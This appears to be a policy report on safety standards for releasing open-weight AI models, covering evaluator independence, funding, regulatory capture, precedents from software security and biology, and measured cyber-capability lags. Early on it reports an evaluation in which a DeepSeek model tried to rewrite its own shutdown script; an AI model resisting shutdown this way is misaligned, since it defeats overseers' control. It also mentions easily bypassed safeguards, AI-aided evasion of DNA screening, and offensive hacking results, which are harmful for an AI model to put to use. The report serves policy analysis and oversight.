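DeepSeek's latest policy illustrates what self-declaration can offer. On 3 December 2026 the company published a 12-page summary of how it manages severe risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A model now needs separate approvals for hosted access and for open weights. DeepSeek will compare each candidate for open release with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. Publishing the policy is better than saying nothing because critics can hold the company to it, but they can't tell from the policy alone whether DeepSeek has followed it.

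About a week earlier, Concordia AI had reported its own evaluation of a DeepSeek model. The model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. The 40% figure is the relevant one for an open release, but a company that wrote only about its hosted service could truthfully have reported 12%.

Concordia AI also helped write the red lines that DeepSeek's policy refers to, and wrote the open-weight framework with Z.AI. Few organisations have the skills for this work, so the same people tend to draft the rules, advise companies and test their models. There is no sign that these overlapping roles distorted Concordia AI's findings, which were unflattering to DeepSeek. But a standard should require evaluators to disclose such ties and should bar them from auditing a developer they have a commercial or drafting partnership with.

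The word "independent" also needs a definition. In its *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, NVIDIA requires an independent committee to approve the detailed assessment of its highest-risk models, and gives its own AI ethics committee as an example. Such a committee may be independent of the team that built the model, which has some value, but it isn't independent of the company that wants to publish the model.

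Published evidence is easier to verify for open models than for closed ones, because any competent laboratory can download the weights and repeat the tests. A developer that exaggerates could therefore be exposed within days. But laboratories can repeat the tests only after release, so outside evaluators must test the most capable models before then.

Certification is currently the least suitable way to check compliance with a release standard. Certificates for management systems typically last three years, with yearly checks, while developers may publish several models a year. A certifier could reasonably confirm that a developer stores dangerous variants securely and runs tests in the required order, but the tests do not provide enough evidence to certify that a model is safe.

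Checking, like testing, should become stricter as the danger rises. Developers should sign a declaration for models well below the thresholds, publish evidence for models near one, and undergo an audit before releasing models at or beyond the open frontier. Government institutes could then concentrate on the few models that may help with weapons, which private auditors lack the information to check.

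### Paying for volunteer and university projects

Most academic and volunteer projects would need only the declaration, because their models fall far below any sensible threshold. A few would need more, such as a university consortium that uses public computing time to train a strong general model, or a small biology group that builds a specialised model with dangerous abilities. These groups have no customers to cover the cost of an audit.

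Large companies have paid for shared security before. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI for the security of open-source software. Two existing open-source security programmes were to manage the money, so the donors did not each run their own scheme. A similar fund could pay for model evaluations.

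OpenAI assumed an attacker with a computing budget of $1 million when it tested gpt-oss. If every model got a full test at that price, the $12.5 million fund would cover only twelve. If screening cost $20,000 a model (an assumed figure) and one model in ten also needed the full test, the average would be $120,000 a model and the fund would cover about 104. Most of the money would still go to full tests, so the screening score that triggers them affects the budget more than the price of screening does.

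Donors to such a fund would include competitors of the projects it served. If donors chose the evaluators, a closed developer could make an open rival's test unusually long, and a chip company that wanted more open models could choose a lenient evaluator. The fund's managers should therefore assign evaluators from a published list and pay them the same whatever they find. Public institutes could also test eligible projects for free, though a project might then wait months.

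Companies that earn money by hosting a model could contribute too. They benefit from the volunteers' work and are far easier to find than individual users. This would slightly raise the price of some hosted open models, but that seems fairer than asking a doctoral student to pay or exempting a dangerous model because its makers are poor.

### The capture objection from both sides

Regulatory capture occurs when companies gain control of the rules that govern them and use those rules for their own benefit. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has accused closed developers of moving toward it. He and other critics argue that safety rules for open weights could protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Axios agrees that closed laboratories would gain from greater scrutiny of open ones.

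Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could gain even from a rule worded the same for everyone. Suppose a standard required every developer to be able to suspend a harmful user within an hour. These companies can already do this, but no publisher of open weights could. Requiring a very expensive audit would favor them less obviously, since a small developer could comply in theory but might go bankrupt doing so.

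Closed developers can fairly answer that a commercial motive doesn't make an argument wrong. Supporters of openness accept the central warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Anthropic has also asked for rules that would apply to itself. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that Amodei wanted mandatory safety testing for all AI models when he declined to join the alliance. In Massachusetts, the company backed a bill requiring independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, public reports of the results, and penalties that the state's attorney general could seek. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

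That split is evidence against the idea that closed-model companies lobby together with one plan. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic is acting selflessly, because a company of its size can afford twice-yearly tests far more easily than a newcomer can.

Firms that profit from open models can capture a standard too, by keeping its requirements minimal. NVIDIA sells more chips when more organisations train and run their own models. Shimel, who broadly supports the alliance, wrote that the company opposes concentration among model makers "while remaining indispensable beneath it". In its launch post, NVIDIA also asked policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and warned against blanket restrictions. A group that lobbies against limits may be reluctant to write one into its own standard, even for a model that needs one.

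Shimel answers that open source has often advanced when commercial and public interests aligned, as with the Linux operating system. NVIDIA has also given money, code and scarce chips to projects it does not control, including a promise of $4 million over three years to one open-source foundation. The contributed tools are open to inspection, so a bad one is hard to hide. This is a good defence of the tools but a weaker defence of a threshold, because people can inspect a threshold closely and still disagree about whether it is too high.

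Business interests don't determine every company's position. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that how a company makes money helps predict its stance, but Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, joined the July letter supporting open weights. Excluding every company with a financial stake would also exclude most of the people who know how the models work. A better rule would give neither camp a majority of votes, publish each member's funding and objections, and leave the final thresholds to people who sell neither models nor chips.

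Drafters can also test the text for capture. For each requirement, they should ask whether a competent open developer could meet it with effort and expense proportionate to the danger. If not, the requirement is in practice a ban on open release, and its supporters should have to defend it as one. The drafters should then apply the draft to models that have already been published. If every model would have passed without any extra test, delay or disclosure, the draft adds nothing to existing practice. It might be right that all those models pass, but the drafters should be able to describe a future model that would fail.

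### Telling a working standard from an announcement

A reader who has just seen a new standard in the news will learn more from these questions than from a long list of supporters, which means little because companies can sign a statement in an afternoon.

1. What test result would stop a release? Words such as "sufficient" or "appropriate" do not answer this.
2. Has any developer delayed, restricted or changed a release because of it? Z.AI's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 is weak evidence, because the company had published no exit test.
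3. Who can change the text, and how? There should be a charter, named decision-makers and a date for the next revision.
4. Do the developers of the most-used open models follow it? A standard that covers only American companies would miss most of the capable models that people download.
5. Who checks, who chose them and who pays them? An in-house committee is a reasonable first check and a poor last one.
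6. Can a small project comply? Look for a cheap first test and a fund, or at least an exemption based on what the model can do.
7. What happens to a developer that breaks the rules? Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at the software company Exabeam, told Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* that the industry needs agreed rules on liability when an agent exceeds its scope. A voluntary body cannot impose liability, but it can publish its finding and withdraw the developer's right to claim compliance.
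8. Where are the failures? After a year of real checking, there should be at least one public report of a model or developer that fell short.

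## What shared standards achieved in open-source software and biology

Release standards for open models are too new to have a public record of failures, but software security and biology have one, which in biology goes back about fifty years. For each precedent, a drafter needs to know what prompted the standard, what it required, whether it changed people's practice, and what lawmakers then did.

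### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

In the 1990s, software companies often ignored people who privately reported security flaws, or threatened to sue them. Some researchers responded by publishing every detail, which pushed companies to act but also showed attackers what to exploit. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure emerged as a compromise. The researcher tells the software's developer first, allows a limited time for a fix, and then publishes the flaw even if no fix exists. The CERT Coordination Center, a response team at Carnegie Mellon University, set its limit at 45 days in 2000. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, chose 90 days when it began in 2014.

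This seems to work because of the threat of publication. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) that once a flaw was public, the chance of the maker releasing a patch at any given moment rose by nearly two and a half times. Google's Project Zero reported that companies took an average of 52 days to repair the flaws it sent them in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Project Zero's figures are weaker evidence because Google was assessing its own programme and had no comparison group.

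Lawmakers were slow to follow. In 2020 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered civilian federal agencies to publish a disclosure policy. A 2022 EU directive told each member state to appoint a team to coordinate reports. According to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026), voluntary efforts still drove most companies' approach until the EU's legal duties began in September 2026. By then the practice was more than 25 years old, so lawmakers could put into law something that already worked.

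### Heartbleed, Log4j and XZ

Disclosure rules assume that someone is available to fix reported flaws. In April 2014 researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that encrypted much of the web's traffic. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim it was much longer, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of nearby data from the server's memory, sometimes including passwords. The OpenSSL project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations.

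Most websites recovered quickly. Durumeric and colleagues (2014) estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that 24% to 55% of the popular sites that used encryption had the flaw at first. Two days after the announcement, 11% still had it, and almost two months later about 3% did. The researchers also emailed the operators of vulnerable machines and found that a warning raised the rate of patching by almost half.

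The Linux Foundation responded to Heartbleed within weeks by starting the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen technology companies each promised $100,000 a year for three years, and some of the money paid developers to work on OpenSSL. The initiative also created a badge for projects that meet a list of good practices, such as telling people how to report a flaw. Projects mostly assess themselves. In 2020 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry collaboration under the Linux Foundation, took over this work. By the badge programme's own account, OpenSSL would have failed about a third of the criteria before Heartbleed and later met all of them. But OpenSSL gained money, staff and public attention at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the criteria contributed.

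A flaw in Log4j tested these arrangements in December 2021. Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record events, and an attacker who got a program to record a certain line of text could make that program download and run hostile code. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud had reported the flaw privately, in line with coordinated disclosure, but attackers were exploiting it before most users had heard of it. The volunteers who maintained Log4j needed several attempts to fix the flaw fully.

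Finding the copies was harder. Google counted more than 35,000 affected Java packages, about 8% of the main public collection. More than 80% of them contained Log4j only indirectly, through another component, so many companies did not know they were using it. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, predicted in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. OpenSSF published a two-year plan costing about $150 million, and companies initially pledged about $30 million towards it. A US Senate bill on open-source software security passed committee and then lapsed.

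The XZ backdoor of 2024 was a deliberate attack from inside a project. XZ is a compression tool that many Linux systems include, and a single volunteer had maintained it for years. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed helpful work for more than two years, while other accounts, which were probably fake, pressed the tired maintainer to share control. Once trusted, Jia Tan hid code in the official releases that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March 2024 because remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then, only test versions and a few frequently updated editions of Linux had included the code.

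The badge criteria would not reliably have caught this. Projects score better on the checklist if they are active and have more than one contributor, and a patient infiltrator improves both. The discovery depended on Freund being observant and on some luck, though openness helped once he was suspicious, because he could inspect the software and trace the cause himself. OpenSSF soon joined another foundation in a useful warning to maintainers about similar approaches to other projects.

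### Whether scorecards and badges improve security

OpenSSF also measures security practice automatically. *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022) describes a tool, launched in November 2020, that scores a project from 0 to 10 on each of 18 checks, such as whether a second person reviews code and whether the project publishes a security policy. The overall score is an average in which checks for the most serious risks count four times as much as checks for the least serious.

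*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022), the first attempt to link the scores to results, found that packages with higher scores had more reported vulnerabilities. The paper suggested that the vulnerability data was too sparse and that practices might take time to have an effect. Well-run projects may also find and report more of their own flaws.

Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, also studied 146,951 packages from npm, the largest collection of JavaScript code. At least one other package depended on each of them. Despite free tools and published advice, security practice had changed little. Of these packages, 87% scored zero for active maintenance, 86% for protecting the main copy of the code from unauthorised changes, and 75% for code review.

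To estimate the effect of good practice, the researchers matched projects that scored above the median with lower-scoring projects of similar age, size, downloads, contributor activity and dependencies. The higher-scoring projects had fewer open vulnerabilities and installed routine updates faster. The vulnerability finding may be partly circular, because one of the 18 checks behind the overall score is whether a project has unfixed vulnerabilities.

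The results were worse for the most urgent task, replacing a component after someone has fixed a known flaw in it. After matching, high scorers took about 75 days longer to do this, although a simple regression had suggested they were faster. Zahan and Williams could measure this for only 15% of the packages. Large, newer projects with many contributors got faster, while small, older ones got slower, perhaps because the extra procedures took up volunteers' time.

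The badge was not among the five practices most closely associated with any of the outcomes. This doesn't prove that the badge is useless, but people drafting a release standard can't cite the result as evidence that badges reduce harm.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Despite the voluntary work, the EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act in October 2024. It sets security requirements for nearly all software and connected devices on the EU market. The published text requires manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, provide security updates, test their products regularly and list the components inside them. The list only has to cover top-level components, so it would miss many of the indirect copies that made Log4j so hard to find.

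The Act treats people who give software away differently from those who sell it. According to the European Commission, supplying free software does not count as commercial activity if its makers do not monetise it. The Act created a category called the open-source software steward for organisations between the two groups. A steward is a legal entity, such as a software foundation, that gives sustained support to free software meant for commercial use.

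| | Manufacturer | Open-source steward | Volunteer who contributes code to someone else's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Meet the security requirements, repair flaws, inform users | Keep a documented security policy, cooperate with authorities | None |
| Reports of exploited flaws | Compulsory since 11 September 2026 | Compulsory from 11 December 2027, as far as the steward takes part in development | Optional |
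| Highest fine | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None | None |

The stewards' exemption from fines originally covered every tier except the highest. In July 2025 the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) closed this gap by changing "paragraphs 3 to 9" to "paragraphs 2 to 9". No steward had duties under the Act yet, but the mistake shows how easily a drafter can impose a company's penalties on a non-profit.

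The reporting duties came first. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available or, for a severe incident, a month after the 72-hour notice. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains on its *Frequently Asked Questions* page that the duty also covers products already on the market.

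Manufacturers file each report once, through ENISA's platform, and choose which national response team receives it first. That team passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is available, but can delay this if sharing the details would create a security risk. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, noted that companies have to type each notification into a web form because the platform's first version cannot accept reports from other software. The platform also doesn't yet accept voluntary reports, including those about near misses.

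Sending a notification under the Act does not by itself increase a company's liability, which gives companies a reason to be candid that the SAFE exchange for AI incidents does not offer. The Act also requires manufacturers to tell affected users and, if they fail to, lets the response team do so, a power that no voluntary scheme could give an outside body.

It is too soon to know whether the reporting duties have reduced attacks, and companies were poorly prepared for them, even though the Act is binding and carries large fines. The Linux Foundation's *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness Report* (2026) found that 66% of respondents were unfamiliar with the Act and that 51% of organisations relied passively on open-source projects for security fixes. *The CRA Readiness Reality*, also from the Linux Foundation, found that even among people who knew of the Act, about four in ten had not worked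 out whether it applied to them, a share that had barely changed in a year. In the same group, 46% were uncertain about its deadlines, down from 51% a year earlier.

Ericsson Software Technology's experience is more encouraging. OpenSSF's *EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA)* page describes how the company, as it prepared for the Act, stopped keeping private versions of open-source components and sent more than 1,400 updates and security fixes to the original projects. OpenSSF promotes this practice, so it chose a favourable example. The mechanism still makes sense, because the law puts the duty on a company with money, and its cheapest way to comply is often to help the volunteers whose code it uses.

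Open-source organisations also changed the law before it passed. GitHub's *What the EU’s new software legislation means for developers* describes years of work with EU lawmakers to avoid unintended harm to open source. The lighter duties for stewards suggest that such efforts had an effect. Those lighter duties were probably easier to win because foundations already had security policies and ways to handle reports. Lawmakers could ask foundations to document what the better-run ones were already doing.

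### The Asilomar meeting and the NIH guidelines

Biologists faced a similar question earlier, and their voluntary rules had a different effect on legislation. By the early 1970s they could cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into bacteria related to those in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread, and he postponed the experiment.

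In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter in the journal Science. They asked researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines. Historians know of no laboratory that openly broke the pause, though nobody monitored compliance.

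About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to end a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Laboratories would combine physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, with biological ones, meaning bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. The participants thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do with the methods of the day.

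The NIH guidelines of June 1976 turned this into detailed rules. They set four levels of physical containment, banned several classes of experiment and required institutions to set up biosafety committees. The rules applied to institutions that received NIH money, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its grants. Private companies could follow them voluntarily.

In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approval. NIH carried out its threat to withdraw funding, and Cline resigned as head of his division. Universities across the United States set up biosafety committees, most of which still exist in some form. Among these precedents, this is the clearest case of a standard changing everyday practice.

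In 1977 Congress nearly went further than the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research. Its members introduced more than a dozen bills, but none became law. Senator Edward Kennedy's would have created a national commission to regulate the research, and a leading House bill would have extended federal rules to private laboratories. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research for several months, and in 1977 it made the NIH guidelines, with additions, binding on every laboratory in the city.

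The guidelines gave members of Congress a working alternative to legislation, and supporters of self-regulation often credit them with making legislation unnecessary. But during the same period, scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and new experiments suggested that the standard laboratory strain of bacteria was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. Kennedy cited the new evidence when he withdrew his support for his own bill, and NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially from 1979. If the experiments had suggested a greater danger, a voluntary standard might not have satisfied Congress.

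Critics have also objected that most of the people at Asilomar did work that the rules would cover. The participants concentrated on accidents and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering living things. This made agreement much easier but left deliberate misuse to be dealt with later.

### The dispute over H5N1 influenza

Misuse became the central issue in 2011. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, working separately with NIH funding, had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Both teams had submitted papers explaining how they did it. That December, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

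In January 2012, 39 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such experiments, later extended to about a year. The research stopped because few laboratories could do it and those that mattered had signed. But the pause began after the experiments were complete, so it could not settle what to do with the results.

The plan to withhold the details failed because public health officials in countries with bird flu outbreaks had a good case for seeing them, and nobody had a system for deciding who qualified or for sending the material lawfully. In March 2012 the board reversed its advice after studying revised papers and hearing new information from the researchers. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared within three months. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper abroad,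 and he got one.

The US government responded by placing conditions on research funding rather than passing a new law. In March 2012 it told agencies to review the research they funded if it involved at least one of 15 dangerous agents and one of seven kinds of risky experiment. It stopped new funding for some flu and coronavirus experiments in 2014, then allowed it again in 2017 under a special review. A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but President Trump ordered officials to replace it that same week. These rules never directly covered laboratories that received no federal money.

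### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have more direct control because they can refuse a customer. In 2002, researchers in New York announced that they had built poliovirus from pieces of DNA bought by mail. In 2006, a reporter for The Guardian ordered a short fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. Both episodes showed that a criminal might not need to steal a virus from a laboratory.

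Several leading gene suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Its members compare each gene order with a database of dangerous sequences, check who the customer is and keep records. A person reviews any suspicious match. The US government issued similar voluntary guidance in 2010. The consortium says its members have about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes, which suggests screening became normal practice among large suppliers before any law required it.

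That leaves about a fifth of capacity outside the consortium, including suppliers that charge less because they do not screen. Laboratories can also buy a benchtop machine and make short pieces of DNA themselves. Membership also does not guarantee that a supplier will refuse an order. In 2017 a Canadian team revealed that it had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA bought legally from a commercial supplier for about $100,000.

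To test the system more directly, researchers at MIT split and disguised orders for parts of the 1918 pandemic flu virus, with the FBI's knowledge, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. The fragments were harmless as delivered, and turning them into a virus would have taken considerable skill. But the result shows that a coverage figure of 80% is a poor measure of how often screening stops someone trying to evade it.

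Suppliers can fix gaps in DNA screening when someone reports them. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) describes how Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software would not recognise their DNA. They told the software's makers confidentially, helped develop a fix and published only afterwards. The updated software caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. This method, called coordinated disclosure, was borrowed from software security, and it succeeded because a small number of companies could install the fix for everyone.

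The law remains unsettled. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revised version within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. At the start of 2026, no federal law required every American supplier to screen. British guidance from 2024 is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory, but the European Parliament and the member states must adopt it before it becomes binding. Lawmakers have taken more than 15 years to get this far, even though suppliers broadly support screening and some have asked for a legal requirement.

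### Where the comparison with open models fails

Each of these standards relied on something people needed, such as a repair, a grant, a market or a delivery. People who have copied a model's weights mostly have no comparable need.

| Precedent | What gave the standard its force | Whether it applies once weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | The maker can issue a repair that most users want | Only when the flaw harms the person running the model |
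| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers want to sell in the EU | To companies that sell products built on the model, but not to private users |
| NIH guidelines | Laboratories depend on grants | To some universities, but not to a company or an anonymous modifier |
| H5N1 pause | Few laboratories could do the work | No, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can continue |
| DNA screening | A customer has to order from a supplier | Not to running the model, but still to buying DNA with its help |

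Besides the speed of updates, open-source software and open models differ in users' reasons to install them. Website owners installed the Heartbleed repair because the flaw endangered their websites. Someone who misuses an open model has no such reason to update. Some software stayed vulnerable for years although its owners wanted it to be safe, so standard-setters should expect almost nothing from updates when users want a model to be unsafe.

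Models are also much harder to inspect than software. Freund could read the suspicious parts of XZ and work out what they did. A backdoor in a model is spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read like code, so when these are published, outsiders can test the model but can't see why it behaves as it does. The software precedents therefore make open models look safer than they are to a reader who assumes that "open" means the same thing in both cases.

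Another difference is that AI developers face more commercial pressure. The biologists of 1974 had few products to sell, and a delay lost them mainly time and priority. A developer that delays an open model may lose customers to a rival in another country within weeks. Biology's record supports this concern, since the NIH guidelines never fully bound private companies, even as a biotechnology industry grew up around recombinant DNA.

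These precedents are still relevant, because most of the differences appear only after publication. Before then, frontier developers have much in common with the laboratories of the 1970s. They are few, work at known addresses, and need expensive equipment. The precedents are therefore most useful for deciding what happens before a developer releases a model's weights, and for governing companies that build on those weights afterwards.

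### Lessons that survive

The history of the NIH guidelines supports starting with strict rules and relaxing them later. NIH could loosen its rules as experiments showed less danger than people had feared, and it could have tightened them again. Nobody can recall published weights, so those who set a standard for open models have a stronger reason than NIH had to start cautiously when the evidence is unclear. They also have the same obligation to relax the standard when the evidence improves, or researchers will reasonably stop taking it seriously.

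Drafters should tie standards to things developers still need from others. A public body that gives a university computing time can require a worst-case test in return, as NIH required biosafety committees. Governments and companies can buy only models that come with the agreed documents. Hosting platforms can refuse to list a model if the uploader will not name the models it was built from. Each measure reaches only part of the field, but together they could cover most organisations that want to be seen to behave well. A well-funded developer with its own computers and no interest in selling to those governments and companies could still ignore all of them.

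The Cyber Resilience Act's division of duties between stewards and manufacturers is a workable model. Under the Act, someone who substantially modifies a product and makes it available takes on a manufacturer's duties for the part affected. The EU's code of practice treats people who significantly alter an AI model in much the same way. Drafters could also copy the Act's protection for companies that report incidents, but only a legislature can make that protection binding on a court.

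The H5N1 dispute shows why restricted access needs preparation. The advisory board recommended sharing details with those who needed them before a system for doing so existed, and the papers were published in full partly because there was no working alternative. A standard for giving vetted researchers access to a dangerous model should specify who will vet them, which legal agreement they will sign and where the weights will be stored, well before any model needs to be restricted.

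DNA screening may stop some attacks outside the model. Someone who designs a virus with an open model's help still has to obtain the DNA, and a supplier can refuse the order. Better screening would reduce the danger from every open and closed model, including those already published. Hacking has no checkpoint as convenient, since an attacker may need only a computer and a connection. A release standard should therefore give credit for outside defences separately in each domain, and only after somebody has tested them as harshly as the MIT team tested the suppliers.

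Funding and measurement matter as much as the rules. OpenSSL improved when companies paid people to work on it, while the maintainers of most npm packages did not follow practices that were freely documented but took time to adopt. This strengthens the case for a fund to test small projects' models. Whoever maintains the standard should also record from the start how many releases changed, how many copies received a repair, and how often a safeguard failed under attack. The study of npm packages had to reconstruct such effects years later and could not measure repair times for 85% of its sample.

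## What a release standard cannot prevent

Even complete records would cover only the developers that follow the standard. If a release standard were well written and every developer that adopted it complied fully, an attacker could still download a dangerous model from a developer that never adopted it, steal one that nobody meant to publish, or attach new tools to a model that passed every test.

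### The hold-out problem

An attacker needs only one dangerous model, so a release standard can fail if a single developer ignores it. In a hypothetical example, five developers each build a model that could help with a serious attack, finishing two months apart from January to September. If each publishes its model as soon as it is finished, attackers have one in January. If four follow the standard and withhold theirs, the date depends on when the fifth finishes. The delay is six months if that developer finishes in July, but there is no delay if it finishes in January.

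If every developer is equally likely to hold out, the average delay is as follows.

| Hold-outs among the five | Average delay before the first dangerous release |
|---|---|
| 5 | None |
| 4 | 12 days |
| 3 | 1 month |
| 2 | 2 months |
| 1 | 4 months |
| 0 | No such release |

The first two developers to adopt the standard together give the world only one extra month, while persuading the last hold-out gains more time than all the earlier adoptions combined. Early adopters therefore accept the disadvantages of restraint long before it does much good. In practice, which developers hold out is not random, so anyone promoting a standard should start with those closest to the frontier, because their refusal would lose the most time.

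A developer can also support a standard but behave partly like a hold-out. Z.AI helped write a risk framework for open models, then published GLM-5.3 with safeguards that simple techniques could defeat. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September. CAISI had already found that the earlier GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

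Supporters of a standard can fairly reply that delay is valuable even when it is temporary. A standard also leaves criminals fewer models to choose from. If only one developer holds out, its model may be too large for a lone criminal to run, or good at hacking but poor at virology, and defenders can concentrate on studying how that model behaves. Hosting platforms and large buyers can also single out a holdout more easily once its competitors have agreed on what counts as careful conduct.

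However, isolation works only on a developer that wants the adopters' business, and it can backfire. If a strict standard leads adopters to publish nothing, honest users will turn to the hold-outs. Hedlin expects this if American companies abandon open weights, and Just Security predicts that ending American open development would redirect users to Chinese models without slowing them. Adopters therefore need to keep offering good open models below the threshold. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set criteria for safety and performance.

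### How far open models trail in hacking

Even without a standard, defenders have some time to prepare, because the best open models trail the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering. The easiest suited a technical person who was new to security, and the eight hardest required at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

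The higher figure comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse.

"Four to seven months" is therefore the spread between two kinds of test, not a margin of error. AISI gives the ranges less weight, partly because it has only a few. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The team did not try hard to draw out the open models' best performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The ranges had no active defenders, which makes every model look more capable than it would be against a well-guarded company.

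The estimate also gives only the age of the closed model that an open one now matches. Open models may take a different amount of time to match today's frontier. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made an unusually large jump in April, and AISI warned that its result could not predict whether open models would repeat it. At first they did not. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot AI's new model was well below the leaders. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 could not use any of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine to run code of its choice, while the strongest models did so with an average of 20. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards and could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3.

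Open models then caught up on roughly the old schedule. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot AI's next model, whose weights came out in November, with a closed Anthropic model from June. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that on one cyber range, Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. "Comparable" is a loose description, because with so few attempts Kimi's true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Using Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier, at the upper end of the range AISI estimated in July. These estimates are close enough that a drafter can reasonably plan on a lag of about half a year.

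Closed models have also advanced. Neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range, but *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult one the institute had built.

### What the delay is worth

Open models' lag behind closed ones translates into a difference in ability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber task a frontier model could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model with a lead of *m* months can handle tasks 2^(*m*/4.7) times as long, or about 1.8 times for four months and 2.8 times for seven. Newer models have improved faster, so the advantage may be larger. During those months, a defender with the best closed model can look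 for flaws that an attacker with the best open one would probably miss.

The lower price of open models reduces the advantage of closed ones. AISI estimated that one full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could pay for about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts help a great deal when success is partly luck, but not when a model cannot manage a step at all. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. The model refused none of the tests, and AISI did not need to modify it.

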